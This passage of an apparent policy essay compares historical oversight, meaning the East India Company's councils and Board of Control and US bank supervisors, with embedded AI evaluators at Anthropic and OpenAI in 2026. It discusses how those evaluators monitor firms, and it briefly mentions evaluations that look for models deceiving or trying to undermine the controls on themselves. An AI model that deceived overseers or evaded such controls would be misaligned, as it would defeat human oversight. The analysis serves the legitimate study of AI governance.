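Governments can also make delay hold AI firms back, by requiring approval before release. Slow mail from London helped Napier because he could keep marching until a reply arrived. It would have held him back if he had needed London's permission for each advance. Mark and Scher compare approval before release to the approval of new medicines, where a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

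OpenAI had to wait in this way for GPT-5.6, even though no law required it. The model had a limited introduction on 26 June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). The French site Clubic, in *OpenAI lance GPT-5.6 jeudi* (2026), then gave 9 July as the date of the general launch, after weeks of negotiations with federal agencies. Though short, the 13-day wait gave officials time to ask questions before the public had the model.

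Longer waits would have greater drawbacks. The executive order of 2 June allows for up to 30 days of early access, and by 新智元's count Anthropic released a model every 26 days in the second half of 2026. If Anthropic always gave the full 30 days, government testers would nearly always have at least one of its models under review. Testers could handle the overlap by reviewing two models at once, but customers would get harmless improvements later. Foreign competitors would not have to wait, and ten Chinese developers released at least 28 flagship models between January and 22 September. A rule about releases would also let a firm keep using and improving the model internally while it waited.

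AI firms could also slow the rate of change itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures partly to propose common limits on how far developers let loss fall. Each firm would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits and does not capture the later stages of training. Mowshowitz adds that firms use different data and ways of dividing up text, which makes their scores hard to compare. For now these are proposals for firms to restrain themselves, and a government would still need a way to check compliance.

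New laws take much longer than orders or negotiated delays, but often for political reasons. Of the AI Act's 1,929 days, lawmakers spent 962 reaching a political agreement and another 236 completing the formalities. They wrote the remaining 731 days, or 38%, into the Act as a waiting period so that firms and regulators could prepare. The agreement, which included rules for general-purpose models, came about a year after ChatGPT's launch. The Commission could not enforce those rules for almost 32 months after that.

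Legislatures can move faster when they want to. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury proposed it. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter AI bill, a delay that the technology did not cause.

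## Can observers inside the firm close the gap?

New laws take years, and an emergency order depends on somebody noticing a problem. An observer working inside the firm could notice it sooner, without waiting for the firm to report it. Britain tried a version of this with the East India Company in 1773, when it sent its own men to sit on the council in Calcutta, and again in 1784, when it put ministers in charge of the company's letters. Bank regulators have long stationed staff inside large banks. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the firm.

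### Three men from London

The Regulating Act of 1773 made Warren Hastings governor-general and gave him a council of four, which decided by majority. Hastings had one vote and a second to break ties, but no veto. One councillor, Richard Barwell, was already a company servant in Bengal. The other three, General John Clavering, Colonel George Monson and Philip Francis, arrived in Calcutta from England in October 1774. For five years only the king could remove a councillor, and only at the directors' request.

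The Act also required the directors, within 14 days of receiving a letter from India, to give the Treasury a copy of anything about revenue and a secretary of state a copy of anything about civil or military affairs. Ministers now heard the news soon after the directors did, but it was still months old, and the Act gave them no right to change the directors' replies.

In Calcutta the three newcomers voted together and outvoted Hastings and Barwell. In March 1775 Francis presented a letter from Nandakumar, a Bengali official, who said that Hastings had taken bribes. The majority decided that he had, and told him to repay the money. Hastings denied that his own council could try him and walked out. The authorities then arrested Nandakumar on an older charge of forgery, and the new Supreme Court had him hanged that August, which probably discouraged others from bringing evidence to the councillors.

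Both sides sent long justifications home, so London had two accounts of events in Bengal, but it still could not settle the quarrel in time. In October 1776 Hastings's agent in London offered the directors his resignation, and they accepted it. But Monson had died in Calcutta about two weeks earlier, which left the council tied and gave Hastings control through his casting vote. When news of the acceptance arrived in June 1777, Hastings disowned the resignation. Clavering claimed Hastings's post, each man held his own council meeting, and the Supreme Court ruled for Hastings.

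Clavering died two months later. Francis stayed until 1780, when Hastings wounded him in a duel. He then went home and helped Burke prepare Hastings's impeachment. The councillors had real power in India, but it depended on three men staying alive and agreeing. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, calls the Act an almost complete failure. In 1786 Parliament let the governor-general overrule his council, so that one person in India would clearly be responsible.

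### Ministers edit the letters

The India Act of 1784 put the overseers in London instead. The Board of Control, made up of ministers and other members of the government, could read the company's despatches to India and alter them before they sailed. If the directors refused to send an altered despatch, the Board could get a court order to compel them.

The Act gave the Board 14 days to return each draft, which was too short, so the company and the Board added an unofficial stage. The company's clerks collected the relevant papers and wrote a first draft, which its chairman and deputy discussed with the president of the Board before the official draft existed. By Philips's account, the clerks rarely took less than six months, and the Board usually kept the draft for another three or four. At least nine months usually passed in London before the 14 days began. Around 1800, when people in India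 usually waited two and a half years for an answer, such paperwork could account for nearly a third of the wait.

The problem got worse as the company's territory grew. The volume of correspondence trebled between 1793 and 1812, and by 1807 London was two years behind with its replies. The Board also had far fewer clerks than the company it was checking, with 31 to the company's 291 in 1833. Nine tenths of the Indian business that London dealt with began at the company's head office, so ministers mostly edited what the company had already written.

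In an 1829 letter to the Board, the company's chairmen called the system "a Government of checks" and said that checks always take time. Instructions rarely reached India in time to be acted on, except on general policy and personal cases. The chairmen still thought London's comments useful, because a judgement on past conduct became a rule for the future.

Lord Ellenborough was the president of the Board who received that letter. Thirteen years later, as governor-general in India, he began the moves that led to the annexation of Sind, and he must have known how long London would take to stop him.

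The Board gave ministers authority over the company's policy, which they had lacked in 1773. But it could not get news to them faster, and the time it spent reading correspondence delayed replies.

### When the supervisor's office closes

Unlike the British experiments, studies of American banks can show whether a nearby observer is still worth having once messages are instant, because regulators have moved or closed some of their offices at times when every bank had a telephone.

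Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator headquartered in Washington with more than 60 field offices. They used the OCC's old internal telephone directories to locate each office between 1984 and 2014. They compared banks whose local office had closed with other banks in the same metropolitan area.

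After a closure, the affected banks kept less capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7% relative to the other banks. That is a modest drop, equivalent to a ratio of 8% falling to about 7.7%. Capital fell because the banks paid out more to shareholders, raising dividends by 10% more than the others did, not because they lost money on bad loans. Two to three years later, they failed more often than the others.

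The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. The researchers think frequent visits let supervisors notice things that financial statements leave out, such as how a manager answers an awkward question. But the OCC did not close offices at random. It tended to merge small offices into larger ones when banking declined around the larger ones, and the comparison within each metropolitan area only partly corrects for this.

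This complicates Anderson's finding that distance had no detectable effect on unauthorised conquest once he accounted for the telegraph. Anderson asked whether anyone had ordered a conquest, which a telegram can settle. Overseeing an AI firm is closer to supervising a bank, where the supervisor has to judge whether a permitted activity has become dangerous and the bank may not volunteer the answer.

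### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. It supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 lenders between them.

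Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated this as a natural experiment. Federally chartered lenders faced the same rules across the country, and the supervisors' office moved for better transport links, not because of trouble among the lenders. Any change found only in that district should therefore reflect the loss of supervisors.

Within about two years, risky property investments as a share of assets had risen roughly 7 percentage points more among lenders there than among lenders elsewhere. The lenders there also grew 15 to 21% faster. Their reported capital looked healthier only because they made more use of accounting devices. Without those devices, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other districts.

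The result held without the lenders in Texas, where an oil-driven property boom was the obvious rival explanation. It also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil. Similar commercial banks in the same district, under a different supervisor, showed no such change. By a rough calculation, the lapse caused about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

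In early 1986 other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection. The increase in risky investment stopped when they arrived, although they knew nothing about the local lenders beforehand.

The study measures the effect of losing supervisors. It provides little evidence about distance, because the office had moved to a city with better flights. The lenders had also just gained permission to make riskier investments, and supervisors may matter less at firms with fewer new options.

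### Examiners who saw and could not act

The savings and loan system split oversight between examiners and supervisors. Examiners read a lender's books and checked for breaches of the rules, but they could not ask for corrections or judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors used the examiners' reports, visited lenders, and could press a board of directors to change course. Most of those who left in 1983 were supervisors.

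Examinations also fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted less than a day, so the evidence does not clearly show that examiners alone were insufficient. The effect of losing supervision is hard to separate from the effect of reduced examination. The published version, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), refers to both in its title, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

Even supervisors with full powers inside a firm can still miss problems or act on them too late. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost around $6 billion. The bank had not fully informed the examiners about the trades, and the OCC began to ask hard questions only after newspapers reported on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had seen many of the problems and had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed in March 2023.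 The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that bank supervisors are commonly criticized for overlooking risks and for often waiting to act on the ones they do find, which makes the eventual crisis more expensive.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed, with bank supervisors in mind, that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the firm kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training of models as well as the finished products.

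Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also lie in a firm's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some of the places where a model runs, and nobody can find those by questioning the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

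Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work, with the aim of bringing evaluators' understanding of the firm's systems closer to the firm's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

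Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. These terms improve on those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. The company can still require redactions, though it describes this power as narrow.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public from METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It cut most of the key evidence, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word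 for what it showed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

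The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining training, tests and internal deployment for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a six-week visit could easily fall between two important models.

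NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four assessors were good choices and welcomed the pilots because they were voluntary. He objected that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

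In one concession, OpenAI lets Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help outsiders judge the results. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. If the agreed scope kept it from examining something important, Apollo could at least say so.

### Who can send the observers home?

The harshest criticism of the idea came a month before METR's team moved in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

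Social ties are a real risk, and bank regulators also worry about them. Gopalan and colleagues tested whether local supervisors grew too lenient towards banks they saw often, and concluded that the benefits of being close outweighed that risk. However, those supervisors worked for the government and did not need a bank's permission to return.

Anthropic and OpenAI let their assessors in by agreement. A contract may oblige them to let a pilot finish, but no American law requires them to renew it or invite anyone else. The British observers had a much stronger position.

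| | Councillors in Calcutta, from 1774 | Board of Control, from 1784 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Act of Parliament | Act of Parliament | Agreement with the firm | Agreement with the firm |
| What they see | All council business | Letters to and from India | Internal tools, much as an employee would | An agreed part of the firm's work |
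| What they can stop | Any decision, if they have a majority | Any despatch the directors want to send | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limits on what they publish | None from the company | None from the company | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay |
| How their role ends | The king removes them at the directors' request | Ministers replace them | No law prevents Anthropic from ending it | The known pilots last six weeks and four months |

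The new assessors have better access to information than the Board of Control had. The Board read letters that were months old, while someone with an employee's access would have known about Mythos Preview within days of 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began to use it. Assessors can also ask for records that nobody has examined. The January break-in was discovered only because Anthropic was collecting material for METR.

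But six people can read only a tiny part of the hundreds of millions of records a large AI firm keeps. Even with 65 examiners at JPMorgan, the OCC did not see the trades in time. Access also can't tell observers what nobody knows, as METR found in its November study.

Major Outram at Hyderabad in 1843 may be the nearest historical parallel to an embedded assessor. He reported that the amirs were giving way, but he could not stop Napier's army.

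The bank studies don't show what observers in that position can achieve, because the supervisors in those studies could act on what they found. After the 1986 inspection, they tried to replace managers and referred more than 500 cases to the Justice Department, so lenders had good reason to behave when supervisors arrived.

An observer without power can still be effective if someone who has it acts on the observer's warnings. Amazon had no authority to withdraw Fable 5, but its warning led the Commerce Department to act within about a day. Andy Jassy could tell the Treasury secretary what his researchers had found without asking Anthropic to approve the wording. OpenAI's assessors would first have to deal with the company's redactions and any request to wait, unless their agreements let them warn officials directly.
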